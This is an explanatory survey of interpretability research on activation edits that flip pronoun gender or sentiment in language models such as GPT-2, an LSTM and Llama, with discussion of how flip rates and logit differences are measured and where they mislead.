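# Single-feature edits that flip a pronoun or a stance in a language model

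## What a feature edit is and how a flip is measured

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. To do this, it computes many thousands of intermediate numbers, and anyone who runs the model on their own machine can overwrite some of them mid-computation. A single-feature edit overwrites some of these numbers to try to change one property of the output, such as the gender of a pronoun or the side a text takes on a policy. Researchers use such edits to learn where a model represents a property and whether it represents that property separately from others.

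GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, completes the prompt "So David is a really great friend, isn't" with "he". In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) overwrote several internal quantities at the end of prompts like this one, and on most of them the model's answer became "she". They didn't change the prompt or the model's weights. Calling this a "single" edit is generous, since it changed several quantities together. Researchers use the word loosely, so it helps to count how many quantities an edit changes.

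### What there is to edit

Each token in the text occupies one position, and at every position the model keeps a vector called the residual stream, which is 768 numbers long in GPT-2 Small. Twelve layers read from this vector and add to it. Each layer has attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier positions to later ones, which is the only way "David" can influence the computation at the end of the prompt. The MLP works on one position at a time. It computes a few thousand numbers, called neurons, and adds a weighted sum of them to the stream. After the last layer, the model turns the residual stream at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and converts the scores into probabilities.

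An activation is any number or vector that the model computes between its input and its output. Most edits act on the residual stream because, as *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) explains, information from the prompt can reach the output only if it is present in the stream, at some position, after every layer. This bottleneck makes the stream a good place to intervene.

Researchers apply the word "feature" to four different things:

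- a neuron, which is one number;
- a direction, which is a fixed vector *a* in activation space. If *a* has length one, the feature's value in an activation *h* is the dot product *a·h*, the distance that *h* extends along *a*;
- a subspace, which several directions span together, so that its value is a short list of numbers;
- a unit of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separately trained network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list.

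A neuron is itself a direction, one that happens to lie along a coordinate axis, so mathematics written for directions covers it too.

### Decoding a property and causing it

Before edits became common, researchers mostly looked for features with probes. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations from many labeled sentences to predict a property of each sentence, such as whether its subject is singular or plural. If the probe does well on new sentences, the property is decodable.

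That leaves open whether the model uses the information. An activation may separate David prompts from Mary prompts because the names differ, while later layers get the pronoun from another part of the stream. *Language Models as Models of Language* (Millière, 2024), a survey chapter, calls probing "fundamentally correlational" and describes two ways it misleads. The model may not use the information the probe finds, or the probe may have learned the property itself from surface cues in its labelled training data. Control tasks with shuffled labels help with the second problem but not the first, which requires changing the activation and observing the output.

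According to Millière, Giulianelli and colleagues edited activations in an older type of network in 2018. They trained a probe for grammatical number, found sentences where the model got verb agreement wrong, and nudged the activation until the probe's reading moved towards the right answer. The model's accuracy improved. In 2021, Elazar and colleagues instead removed properties from activations and found that a property can be easy to decode but matter little to the model's predictions.

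Later work still finds a gap between detecting a concept and changing the output. For truthfulness and sentiment, *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports that the direction that best detects the concept differs from the direction that best changes the output in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) compares the SAE units a probe relies on with the units to which the model's true-or-false answer is most sensitive, and concludes that many of the probe's units are readouts. It estimates sensitivity from gradients, which describe the effect of very small changes, so this is weaker evidence than a full edit would provide. In contrast, *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) reports that an edit along the line between two groups of activations tends to work better when the groups are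 better separated. This finding is a correlation and covers only one method of building directions. Overall, decoding seems to be a decent way to find candidates but a poor way to confirm them.

### The edits as formulas

Let *h* be an activation and *a* a direction of length one. Every edit to a direction replaces the feature's old value with a new one and leaves the rest of *h* alone:

*h′* = *h* + (new value − *a·h*) *a*

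The types of edit differ only in where the new value comes from. In the last row, *b* is the activation from the prompt under test (the base) and *s* is the activation from another prompt (the source).

| Edit | New value | Edited activation |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation to zero | 0 | *h* − (*a·h*) *a* |
| Ablation to the average | *m*, the feature's mean over many texts | *h* + (*m* − *a·h*) *a* |
| Steering by addition | old value plus a chosen amount *α* | *h* + *αa* |
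| Steering to a fixed value | a chosen number *c* | *h* + (*c* − *a·h*) *a* |
| Swap | the feature's value in the source | *b* + (*a·s* − *a·b*) *a* |

To edit a subspace, one makes the same edit along each of its directions, which must be orthogonal, and adds up the changes. The most extreme edit replaces the whole vector, *h′* = *s*, which transfers everything in the source activation, including gender.

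Ablation tests whether the model needs a feature, but it does not choose a new answer. A model without its gender feature may produce "they" or whichever pronoun is more common. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) point out in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that zero is an arbitrary value, which makes the feature's average a slightly more principled choice. An ablation with no effect proves little, because later components can compensate for the missing feature. In work the paper cites, they made up for about 70% of the contribution that an ablation had removed.

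Steering requires choosing how large a vector to add. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026), a study of how models represent the correctness of an answer, used a steering vector 5% as long as a typical activation and multiplied it by values from −5 to 5, so the largest edit was a quarter of the typical activation's length. The study used random vectors and vectors at right angles to the learned one as controls, which are needed to tell whether an effect comes from the vector's direction or only from its size. In the main test, only the learned direction had a statistically significant effect.

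A swap gives the most control, because the choice of source determines what the experiment tests. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the base prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Swapping in activations from "The Louvre is in" targets the landmark, while swapping them in from the same phrase in Italian targets the language. For pronouns, the natural source is the base sentence with "David" changed to "Mary".

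The terminology varies between papers. A swap is also called an "interchange intervention" or "activation patching". Ahmad and colleagues use "swapping" for a form of what is called steering to a fixed value above, in which they set each feature to its average over prompts of the other gender.

### Measuring the flip

The basic measure is the logit difference, the model's score for one candidate word minus its score for another. To get probabilities, the model exponentiates every score and divides by the same total. The total cancels, and the logit difference equals the logarithm of a ratio:

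LD = logit(he) − logit(she) = ln [ *p*(he) / *p*(she) ]

Suppose *p*(he) = 0.8 and *p*(she) = 0.1. The logit difference (LD) is then ln 8, or about 2.08. An edit that lowers it by 3 leaves about −0.92, which makes "she" about 2.5 times as likely as "he", since *e* to the power 0.92 is about 2.5. If the two words still share 0.9 of the probability, "she" has 0.64 and "he" has 0.26. But the logit difference would be almost the same if "she" had 0.005 and "he" had 0.002, and the model would then almost always produce some other word.

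Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference most, and Zhang and Nanda (2023) also recommend it in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*. Raising both words' logits equally doesn't change it. Each component adds its contribution to the residual stream, and the logit difference rises or falls roughly in proportion, whereas adding 2 to one logit can raise a word's probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. However, an edit that only damages the model can look like a success. If it wrecks the computation and flattens the probabilities, the logit difference will fall from 2.08 towards zero. Damage alone wouldn't be expected to push it far past zero, so a large difference of the opposite sign is better evidence than a fall, and checking each word's logit separately is better still.

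The flip rate is the share of prompts on which an edit turns the preferred answer into its opposite. Papers define "preferred" differently. Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, use the sign of the logit difference, while Ahmad and colleagues use the model's prediction and leave out prompts where it first predicted neither pronoun. If the model first predicts "he" and an edit puts "they" on top, "she" second and "he" third, the sign has flipped but the prediction has not become "she". Flip rates also don't show how far an edit moved the model. In the worked example, an edit worth 2.0 fails and one worth 2.2 succeeds, though they are nearly the same. Even a small edit can flip a prompt on which the model was nearly undecided, so Liu and Chen keep only prompts with a starting margin above 1. Work on learned subspaces reports a related measure, interchange intervention accuracy,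 which is how often the output after a swap matches what a hypothesis predicts.

Arora and colleagues use the log odds-ratio, which compares the model before the edit with the model after it (*p′*):

ln [ *p*(he) / *p*(she) × *p′*(she) / *p′*(he) ] = LD before − LD after

The score is 3 in the worked example and 0 for an edit that does nothing. Their benchmark has 29 linguistic tasks and uses Pythia, a family of open research models. Swaps along a probe's direction often have a substantial effect. In the 6.9-billion-parameter version, they averaged 3.42, taking the best position at each layer, compared with 0.01 for a random direction.

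### Four questions for every experiment

A flip on its own is thin evidence. Each experiment in this literature has to answer four questions:

1. Did the output flip?
2. Did anything else change?
3. Does the edit work on prompts unlike those used to find it?
4. Was its size within the range the model itself produces?

The logit difference covers only two entries in a vocabulary of about 50,000, so it misses almost every side effect. An edit that turns "he" into "she" might also turn singular into plural, or ruin the sentence that follows. One general check is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the whole probability distribution has moved. It registers any change but doesn't identify which property changed. To identify that, researchers need a separate test for each property that should have stayed the same, and they have to think of these tests in advance.

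Careful researchers find a direction on one set of prompts and test it on another. Arora and colleagues train on 400 examples per task and evaluate on 100 separate ones. Both sets use the same sentence templates, so the test rules out a direction that works only for particular words but does not show whether the edit would work with a different word order. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that patching results do not establish anything beyond the kind of prompt tested.

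The size of an edit matters because a large one can put the model in a state that no text would produce. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15. They also show that a modest swap can have the same effect. Suppose the natural activations of some class fill a disc of radius *r*, centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (*r*, 0) and the second from (0, *r*) gives (*r*, *r*), which lies outside the disc, *r*√2 from the centre, even though each coordinate is within its natural range. When Grant and colleagues tested three common methods on language models, all three produced activations outside the natural distribution. Often this is harmless, because later layers ignore the unnatural part. But an edit can also activate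 a pathway that ordinary text never uses, so that the model gives the expected answer through a mechanism unrelated to how it normally picks a pronoun.

In four models, Liu and Chen planted hidden pathways that were inactive on every test prompt, then checked which successful edits depended on them. The obvious warning sign is an edited activation far from natural ones, but on a he/she task it did worse than chance at identifying those edits. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful edits relied on neurons operating outside their normal range. In Qwen2.5-7B, a larger model from Alibaba, about 30% did in one condition, a verb agreement task where the researchers deliberately excluded from their search the directions most likely to carry the real signal. The method is unreliable when every neuron stays within its normal range and only the combination is unusual, as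 in the disc example.

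## Edits to single neurons

### The sentiment neuron

The best-known single-neuron edit is slightly older than the transformer. In *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017) at OpenAI trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon product reviews. A recurrent network reads text in order, here one byte at a time, and carries a vector called the hidden state from each step to the next. This model's neurons, or units, are the 4,096 entries of that vector, so they are part of its running memory, unlike a transformer's neurons.

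Radford and colleagues found the unit while fitting a sentiment classifier to the model's hidden states. The classifier relied on surprisingly few units, and on this one most. A threshold on its value sorted IMDB film reviews into positive and negative with 92.30% accuracy, compared with 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. These figures measure how well sentiment can be decoded from the unit, not the effect of editing it.

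Radford and colleagues then fixed the unit at −1 or +1 at every step while the model wrote reviews from scratch, and printed five samples of each kind. The positive samples mostly praise the product and the negative ones mostly complain, although one negative sample opens with "Great little item". They noted this mixture and suggested that it might reflect the training reviews, which include over five times as many five-star ratings as one-star ratings. They gave no success rate and did not compare the results with unedited samples or with samples produced by fixing a different unit. The edit also did not flip any particular answer, since the model had no earlier answer to change. OpenAI's *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), a blog post on the same work, describes a "direct dial" for sentiment. The ten samples make that description plausible but do not measure the effect.

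The paper also suggested that this one neuron held almost all of the model's information about sentiment. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, tested this by removing the neuron from the classifier's input and retraining the classifier. On a standard set of short film reviews, accuracy went from 91.76% to 91.87%. They also trained 1,000 classifiers on 100 randomly chosen neurons each, and most were more accurate than a classifier trained on the sentiment neuron alone. Many other neurons evidently carry the same information. But Donnelly and Roegiest never edited the model while it was generating text, so their result doesn't show whether changing the neuron's value changes the sentiment of what the model writes.

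*Your AI, On a Dial* (2026) adds a constant to one MLP neuron of a transformer, at every token of the prompt and the generated text, to control the model's bias on investment questions.

### Learning which neurons to change

If editing one neuron isn't enough, the next step is to try several together, but a network with 1,300 neurons has about 118 billion different sets of four, too many to test one by one. In *Sparse Interventions in Language Models with Differentiable Masking*, De Cao, Schmid and colleagues (2021) turned the search for a set into a training problem. They used an existing LSTM, a common type of recurrent network, with two layers of 650 units, which had been trained on about 80 million tokens of English Wikipedia.

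Their edit has two learned parts. The mask *m* holds a 0 or a 1 for each unit, and the vector *b* holds a replacement value for each unit. The edited hidden state is

*ĥ* = (1 − *m*) ⊙ *h* + *m* ⊙ *b*

where ⊙ means multiplying entry by entry. A unit with a 0 in the mask keeps its value, and a unit with a 1 takes its value from *b*. This amounts to steering several neurons to fixed values, which are the same for every prompt.

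Training adjusts *m* and *b* to make the following ratio as small as possible over all the training prompts:

*p*(word the model preferred) / *p*(the alternative)

An edit succeeds if it lowers the ratio from above 1 to below 1. The logarithm of the ratio is the logit difference, so the success rate is the fraction of prompts on which the edit flips the sign of that difference. The rate includes all prompts, even those on which the model's original preference was slight.

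To keep the edit small, De Cao and colleagues penalise the number of ones in the mask, which is known as an L0 penalty. The penalty's weight rises while the count is over a chosen limit. Because the count changes in whole steps, gradient descent has no slope to follow. During training they replace each mask entry with a random number between 0 and 1 that has a nonzero probability of being exactly 0, and they learn the probabilities, which can change smoothly. After training, they set entries with an expected value above 0.5 to 1 and the rest to 0. A further term penalises changes to the model's other predictions, measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the original and edited outputs, averaged over the positions in the sentence.

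The pronoun prompts follow the pattern "The economist [verb] because", which the model continues with "he" or "she". Seventeen templates and 169 professions give 2,873 sentences, of which 200 were for testing. The edit takes place at the second token, the profession, before the model reaches the pronoun. None of the professions has a gender by definition, so the edit changes the model's guess about the gender of an economist or a nurse. The experiment does not show whether it could also change the gender of "king".

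For verbs, De Cao and colleagues made the same kind of edit at the subject, for example "doctors", to turn a later plural verb into a singular one or the reverse. They also tried both tasks with the edit repeated at every token. With the penalty on other changes switched on, the results were:

| Property | Where the edit acts | Average number of units | Flip rate | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
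| Pronoun gender | subject only | 5.7 | 95.8% | 0.009 |
| Pronoun gender | every token | 3.3 | 100% | 0.075 |
| Verb number | subject only | 5.0 | 88.8% | 0.032 |
| Verb number | every token | 3.3 | 99.3% | 0.075 |

Changing fewer than six of the 1,300 units once was enough to flip nearly all the pronouns. Without the penalty on other changes, the pronoun edit used 7.0 units and succeeded 98.6% of the time. Repeating the edit at every token flips more answers with fewer units, but it disturbs the model's other predictions far more, about eight times as much for pronouns.

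De Cao and colleagues conclude from the low KL divergence that these units play no other discernible role. This evidence is weaker than it looks because the average covers short template sentences and includes the positions before the edit, where the divergence is necessarily zero. If one of the units also helped to close a quotation, these sentences would not show it. Another concern is that most of the learned values for the pronoun edit are ±1.00. An LSTM computes each unit's value as a number between 0 and 1 times a number between −1 and 1, so a unit can approach ±1 but not reach it. The results don't show how often units come close to this limit in ordinary text.

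### Whether the set of neurons is unique

Training starts from random choices, so De Cao and colleagues ran the single-token pronoun search ten times and recorded which units it selected.

| Unit | Share of runs | Value for "he" | Value for "she" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 288 | 100% | −1.00 | −0.89 |
| 456 | 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 563 | 100% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 474 | 60% | 1.00 | −0.72 |
| 5 | 50% | 1.00 | −0.99 |
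| 336 | 20% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 464 | 20% | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 490 | 20% | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 455 | 10% | −1.00 | −0.24 |
| 646 | 10% | −1.00 | 1.00 |

The shares add up to 4.9 units per run, made up of the three that always appear and about two of the other seven. The solution is therefore not unique, probably in part because of the L0 penalty. If two units do the same job, changing both incurs twice the penalty of changing one, so the search keeps whichever it finds first. A unit missing from a run may still encode gender. The three units' presence in every run also doesn't prove that they are sufficient by themselves or that every successful edit needs them.

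Unit 288 takes nearly the same value whichever pronoun the edit is meant to produce, so it can hardly determine whether the model writes "he" or "she". Its value may help the other units take effect, but nobody has tested this. The search always picks all three units, but that alone doesn't justify calling them all "gender neurons".

Which units the search selects also depends on when the edit happens. When De Cao and colleagues repeated the edit at every token, the search selected a different group of six units, and only unit 456 was in both groups. They suggest that the units edited at the subject trigger a memory of gender, which other parts of the network then store. The unit numbers fit this idea if they run through the first layer and then the second. In that case, all ten units in the table are in the first layer, while five of the six from the repeated edit are in the second.

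The units selected for verb number were more consistent across runs, but editing them flipped the prediction less often. Four units (79, 93, 498 and 630) appeared in all ten runs, and only two others appeared at all, one in six runs and the other in three. All six take values of opposite sign for singular and plural. None is among the ten pronoun units, which is compatible with separate storage, though De Cao and colleagues didn't test whether the pronoun edit changes verb number.

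In *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) studied the same network by setting each unit to zero in turn. Removing unit 776 significantly harmed verb agreement only for plural subjects, and removing unit 988 did so only for singular ones. When De Cao and colleagues edited every token, their search selected unit 776 in all 25 runs and unit 988 in 44% of them. It also selected units 79 and 498 in every run, which the earlier study hadn't identified. Setting one unit to zero at a time can miss units that matter only in combination with others, or units whose inactive value isn't zero.

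### Suppressing a pronoun and flipping it

Transformers have since replaced recurrent networks in most language models. Veloso and Schütze (2026), in *GKnow*, looked for gender neurons in two transformers, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-7B. GKnow is a benchmark of prompts that separates factual gender, which is part of a word's meaning ("sister", "king"), from stereotypical gender ("nurse", "pilot"). It counts the gender of first names such as Mary as factual.

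Veloso and Schütze ranked the MLP neurons using integrated gradients. They raised each neuron from zero to its actual value in 20 steps and measured at each step how fast the probability of the expected word changed with the neuron's value. They then multiplied the average of these slopes by the neuron's actual value to get its score, and set the highest-ranked neurons to zero.

In OLMo, they removed just the top five neurons and looked at the ten likeliest next tokens on prompts that call for a pronoun after a stereotyped subject, such as "The nurse is nice, isn't". Out of 780 words tagged by part of speech, personal pronouns fell from 308 to 130, while base-form verbs rose from 232 to 344 and adverbs from 44 to 80. The edit suppressed pronouns, but the tally can't show whether it flipped them, because "he" and "she" are both personal pronouns and replacing every "she" with "he" would have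 left the total unchanged.

The ranking method probably explains part of this. A neuron that raises the probability of "he" and "she" equally also raises the probability of the expected word, so it can rank high without distinguishing gender. In De Cao and colleagues' ratio, its effect would cancel out. Veloso and Schütze also listed the words that individual neurons promote and suppress, and some of the "gender" neurons look more like neurons for pronouns in general. One OLMo neuron that ranks high on all four types of pronoun prompt separates object forms ("him", "them" and "her") from subject forms ("he" and "she"). Another does separate gender, with "she", "her" and "hers" at one end of its list and "he", "his" and "himself" at the other.

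They measured flips separately, by checking whether the model preferred the expected gender, the opposite gender, or a neutral word ("they" or "person"). The table gives the percentages for stereotypical prompts, and the last column gives the percentage of factual prompts on which the model still preferred the correct gender.

| Model and edit | Expected | Opposite | Neutral | Correct on factual prompts |
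|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, no edit | 78.75 | 21.25 | 0.00 | 100.00 |
| Llama, top 50 set to zero | 52.50 | 17.50 | 30.00 | 89.56 |
| Llama, top 50 set to average | 68.75 | 28.75 | 2.50 | 98.90 |
| OLMo, no edit | 77.50 | 16.25 | 6.25 | 98.90 |
| OLMo, top 50 set to zero | 66.25 | 22.50 | 11.25 | 93.41 |
| OLMo, top 50 set to average | 61.25 | 25.00 | 13.75 | 73.08 |

Setting Llama's neurons to zero moved many answers to the neutral word and made opposite-gender answers less common. Setting them to their average instead moved most of the affected answers to the opposite gender. Whether an ablation suppresses an answer or flips it therefore depends partly on the replacement value. Neither value is consistently less damaging, since the average did much less damage to factual gender in Llama and much more in OLMo. The samples are also small. The percentages on stereotypical prompts change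 in steps of 1.25 points, which suggests about 80 prompts, so a change of 7.5 points would be only six prompts.

One way to deal with this is to try several replacement values on the same neurons. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) uses both kinds of ablation and two kinds of swap, one from an arbitrary prompt and one from a deliberately chosen source. It edits the neurons only at the last token of the prompt and doesn't count ties as flips.

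Editing a single neuron can sometimes flip a transformer's answer, at least on factual questions. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) describes a neuron that is active when a model is about to name a state capital. On questions that require reasoning from Dallas to Texas to Austin, steering this neuron changed the top answer from the capital to the state in most examples. The researchers found the neuron without a sparse autoencoder, the usual alternative when individual neurons are hard to interpret. But even this flip may come from suppression. "Texas" is the intermediate step, so weakening the step from state to capital could leave "Texas" as the strongest remaining answer.

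### Neurons shared by fact and stereotype

Veloso and Schütze wanted to know whether an edit could remove a stereotype without changing factual gender. They compared the 100 highest-ranked neurons for prompts about words like "sister" with the 100 highest-ranked for prompts about stereotyped subjects like "nurse". The two lists shared 70 neurons in Llama and 84 in OLMo when the model had to produce a pronoun, and 57 and 76 when it had to produce a word such as "female".

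The overlap is much smaller between different kinds of answer. For stereotyped subjects, the pronoun list and the gender-word list share only 9 neurons in Llama and 22 in OLMo. So the ranking depends more on the word the model is about to produce than on whether the subject's gender comes from a definition or a stereotype. Many of these neurons probably act late in the computation, where they help turn an already determined gender into a particular word. That would explain why the same neurons appear for both definitions and stereotypes, though the model might still process the two separately earlier on.

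Related properties may tend to share neurons. *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models* (2026), which also searches for sets of neurons that produce a chosen behaviour, finds that the sets overlap more when the concepts are closer in meaning.

Veloso and Schütze zeroed 50 of Llama's top neurons that appeared only in the ranking for stereotypes, and the model's preferred answer did not change on any prompt. Zeroing 50 random neurons had no significant effect either, so the damage from the main ablation depended on which neurons were removed. The result for the stereotype-only neurons is a warning for methods that select neurons for exclusivity. *Neuron-Level Interventions for Gendered and Gender-Neutral Generation in Language Models* (2026), for instance, keeps neurons whose activations clearly favour one gender category over the others, which tests only whether the category can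 be decoded from those activations.

Shared neurons also make it easy to misjudge an attempt to remove bias. Veloso and Schütze ran the edited models on DiFair, a benchmark of sentences from Wikipedia and Reddit, and measured the gap in probability between masculine and feminine words. Setting 50 neurons to zero in Llama shrank the gap from 6.48 to 2.23 points on sentences without gender cues, where a smaller gap looks like less bias. It also shrank the gap from 45.57 to 15.30 points on sentences that specify a gender, where the gap should be large.

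## Edits to directions found in the model's weights

A property such as gender need not line up with individual neurons. Ahmad and colleagues looked for other directions in the weights of GPT-2 Small instead of its activations. This gives thousands of candidates before the model has processed any text. They then used prompts to find which candidates vary with gender.

### How a head's output divides into directions

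GPT-2 Small has 12 attention heads in each of its 12 layers. At the end of "So David is a really great friend, isn't", each head takes a weighted average of the normalised residual stream vectors at all positions up to that point. If a head attends mostly to "David", the average mostly reflects the vector at that position. Each head then multiplies its average by a fixed matrix, the OV (output-value) matrix, and adds the result to the residual stream at the last position. Ahmad and colleagues put a constant 1 in front of the average so that the matrix can include the bias terms. If *ν* is the extended average and *W* the extended matrix, the head's output is *νW*.

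Training fixes *W*, so one can study it without any prompt. Singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard tool of linear algebra, rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple parts. Each part has an input direction *u*, an output direction *v* (both of length one) and a non-negative number *σ*, the singular value. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. The head's output becomes

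*y* = *σ*₁(*ν·u*₁)*v*₁ + *σ*₂(*ν·u*₂)*v*₂ + …

*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same decomposition to the image-and-text model CLIP. It describes *u* as the direction a head reads from, *v* as the direction it writes to, and *σ* as the strength of the link between them. Only the coefficient *ν·u* depends on the prompt, so a head can write only along a fixed list of directions, and the prompt determines how far it writes along each. Each head's extended OV matrix has 65 of these directions, for a total of 9,360 across the 144 heads. MLP weights have a similar structure, which *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* uses to split them into pairs of detectors and effectors, but the pronoun edits involve only attention heads.

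### Reading a direction as words

An output direction is a vector in the residual stream, so one can multiply it by the unembedding matrix, which the model normally uses to turn the final stream into logits. This gives one number per vocabulary token and shows which tokens the direction raises most. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), Millidge and Black related OV singular vectors to the vocabulary this way in 2022. Ahmad and colleagues call the result a "logit receptor" and found several whose highest-scoring tokens included gendered words.

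The table lists five of them. L10.H9.SV0 means layer 10, head 9, singular vector 0, all counted from zero. The last column is the singular value times the difference between the two average coefficients. This is the distance along *v* between a typical masculine prompt and a typical feminine one.

| Direction | Words it raises most | Singular value | Mean coefficient, masculine prompts | Mean coefficient, feminine prompts | Difference in output |
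|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L9.H7.SV1 | His, his, He, he | 8.87 | +0.115 | −0.453 | 5.0 |
| L11.H8.SV6 | his, His, him, He | 6.52 | +0.134 | −0.412 | 3.6 |
| L10.H9.SV0 | her, she, She, herself | 9.15 | −0.273 | +0.652 | 8.5 |
| L10.H9.SV1 | her, she, herself, She | 7.87 | −0.241 | +0.512 | 5.9 |
| L11.H7.SV0 | herself, Her, her, hers | 22.07 | +0.755 | +0.774 | 0.4 |

A negative coefficient reverses a direction's effect, so L10.H9.SV0 lowers "she" in masculine prompts and raises it in feminine ones. The signs are partly a convention because singular vectors have no intrinsic orientation, as *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels* (2026) notes. Reversing both *u* and *v* leaves the head's output unchanged, but it swaps the most promoted and most suppressed words and changes the sign of every coefficient.

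The model uses all four directions that separate the genders for both masculine and feminine prompts, which complicates the paper's description of separate "he" and "she" receptors that the model activates as needed. Women's names produce the stronger signal on each direction, with an average coefficient further from zero than men's names produce. For example, L9.H7.SV1 looks masculine from its word list, but it contributes only about 1.0 towards "he" in masculine prompts (8.87 × 0.115) and about 4.0 against it in feminine prompts.

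The two directions in head 10.9 may also be parts of a single gender signal. They promote nearly the same words, their coefficients move in the same way, and their singular values are fairly close. SVD finds large directions at right angles to each other, regardless of their meaning, so it can split one signal between two vectors. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they have no formal justification for treating singular directions as meaningful units.

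### Selecting directions with a mask

Ahmad and colleagues learned a mask to find out which directions matter for the task. They used it to find the smallest set of directions that preserves the model's predictions, whereas De Cao and colleagues had used a mask over neurons to find the smallest set that would change the answer.

Every direction gets a number *m* between 0 and 1. The method runs the model on the real prompt together with activations from a corrupted prompt, a slightly altered version that should have a different answer. In the OV and MLP matrices, a direction with *m* = 1 keeps its coefficient from the real prompt and one with *m* = 0 takes its coefficient from the corrupted prompt. Training minimises

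KL(original predictions ‖ masked predictions) + *λ* × (sum of all *m*)

where *λ* sets the price of keeping a direction.

On the pronoun task, training pushed 96.8% of the directions below 0.01. The masked model had an accuracy of 0.75, compared with 0.77 for the full model, and an exact-match score of 0.86. The method did less well on a task in which the model completes a year that must be later than another year. Pruning 95.2% of the directions there gave an exact-match score of 0.33.

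Most of the pruned directions still carry values from a nearly identical sentence, so "pruned" is a slightly misleading word for them. These values preserve whatever the two prompts have in common, such as the fact that a pronoun should come next, and the remaining 3% only have to supply the difference between the prompts. The exception is the query-key matrices, which determine where each head attends. The method removes their pruned directions entirely.

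The last direction in the table, L11.H7.SV0, has nearly the same coefficient in masculine prompts (+0.755) as in feminine ones (+0.774). The difference is about as large as the standard deviation within each group. The head adds roughly 17 units in this direction whether the name is David or Mary, and the direction's learned mask value is 0.000013. Anyone reading only the weights would probably still pick it as the model's main gender direction, because it promotes "herself" and "Her" and its singular value is more than twice as large as any other in the table.

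A near-zero mask shows only that the corrupted prompt can supply the same value, which isn't enough to support Ahmad and colleagues' inference that the model doesn't use this direction for the task. The constant push towards feminine words might still affect the model's overall tendency to output "she", for example by offsetting a push towards masculine words from another component. They didn't ablate the direction, which would be necessary to test this. The comparison does establish that a direction's word list shows what it writes but not when, so prompts of both kinds are needed to tell whether the direction distinguishes gender.

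### One direction worked through

For a masculine prompt, the edit goes as follows:

1. Average each selected direction's coefficient over the feminine prompts. Call this *μ*.
2. Compute the direction's coefficient *a* in the prompt at hand.
3. Add *k*(*μ* − *a*)*σv* to the residual stream at the last token, after the last layer.
4. Normalise the edited vector and convert it to logits as usual.

During the edit, the researchers multiply the singular value by an amplification factor *k*. The edit sets the coefficient to the feminine average *μ* only when *k* = 1. At higher amplification, the coefficient moves from its original value *a* to *a* + *k*(*μ* − *a*), which is *k* times the distance to the average and so far past it.

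For L10.H9.SV0, a typical masculine prompt has a coefficient of −0.273 and contributes 9.15 × −0.273, or about −2.5, along the direction. The feminine average is +0.652, which contributes about +6.0. Replacing the masculine coefficient with the feminine average, without amplification, therefore changes the contribution by about 8.5. With the paper's largest amplification, 20, the change is about 169, which is equivalent to a coefficient of +18.2. That is about 28 times the feminine average and more than 460 standard deviations above it, since coefficients in feminine prompts have a standard deviation of 0.038.

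These are distances in the residual stream, not logits. How much a change of 8.5 raises "she" over "he" depends on the angles between *v* and the two words' unembedding vectors. The paper doesn't report these angles for single directions.

### Flip rates at each amplification

Ahmad and colleagues ran four versions of the edit. Two swapped all the gender directions, one in masculine prompts and one in feminine prompts. The other two swapped only the directions that matched the prompt's gender. The table gives the flip rate and, in brackets, the average logit difference after the edit, which is the score for the originally correct pronoun minus the score for the opposite one. Before the edit, the averages were +2.53 for masculine prompts and +2.84 for feminine ones.

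| Amplification | All directions, "he" to "she" | All directions, "she" to "he" | Masculine directions only, "he" to "she" | Feminine directions only, "she" to "he" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (none) | 83.5% (−1.10) | 4.7% (+1.01) | 8.9% (+0.60) | 2.8% (+2.05) |
| 2 | 100% (−3.82) | 67.0% (−1.73) | 43.0% (−0.44) | 12.3% (+0.35) |
| 5 | 100% (−11.80) | 100% (−9.87) | 100% (−3.53) | 99.1% (−4.75) |
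| 10 | 100% (−23.96) | 100% (−22.37) | 100% (−8.60) | 100% (−13.04) |
| 15 | 100% (−34.16) | 100% (−32.72) | 100% (−13.50) | 100% (−20.73) |
| 20 | 100% (−42.31) | 100% (−40.82) | 100% (−18.15) | 100% (−27.59) |

The percentages fit if they are based only on prompts where the model had already predicted the pronoun in question, which would be 79 of the 150 masculine prompts and 106 of the 156 feminine ones. The model's first prediction would then have been correct only about 60% of the time, well below the 77% accuracy the paper reports for the same task, and the paper doesn't explain the gap.

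Without amplification, swapping all the directions flipped 66 of 79 pronoun predictions one way and 5 of 106 the other, or 38% overall. Flipping all of them required fivefold amplification. The paper's appendix, which claims "near-complete" reversal "at higher scales", therefore describes the edits better than its main text, which claims that they flip predictions "with perfect accuracy".

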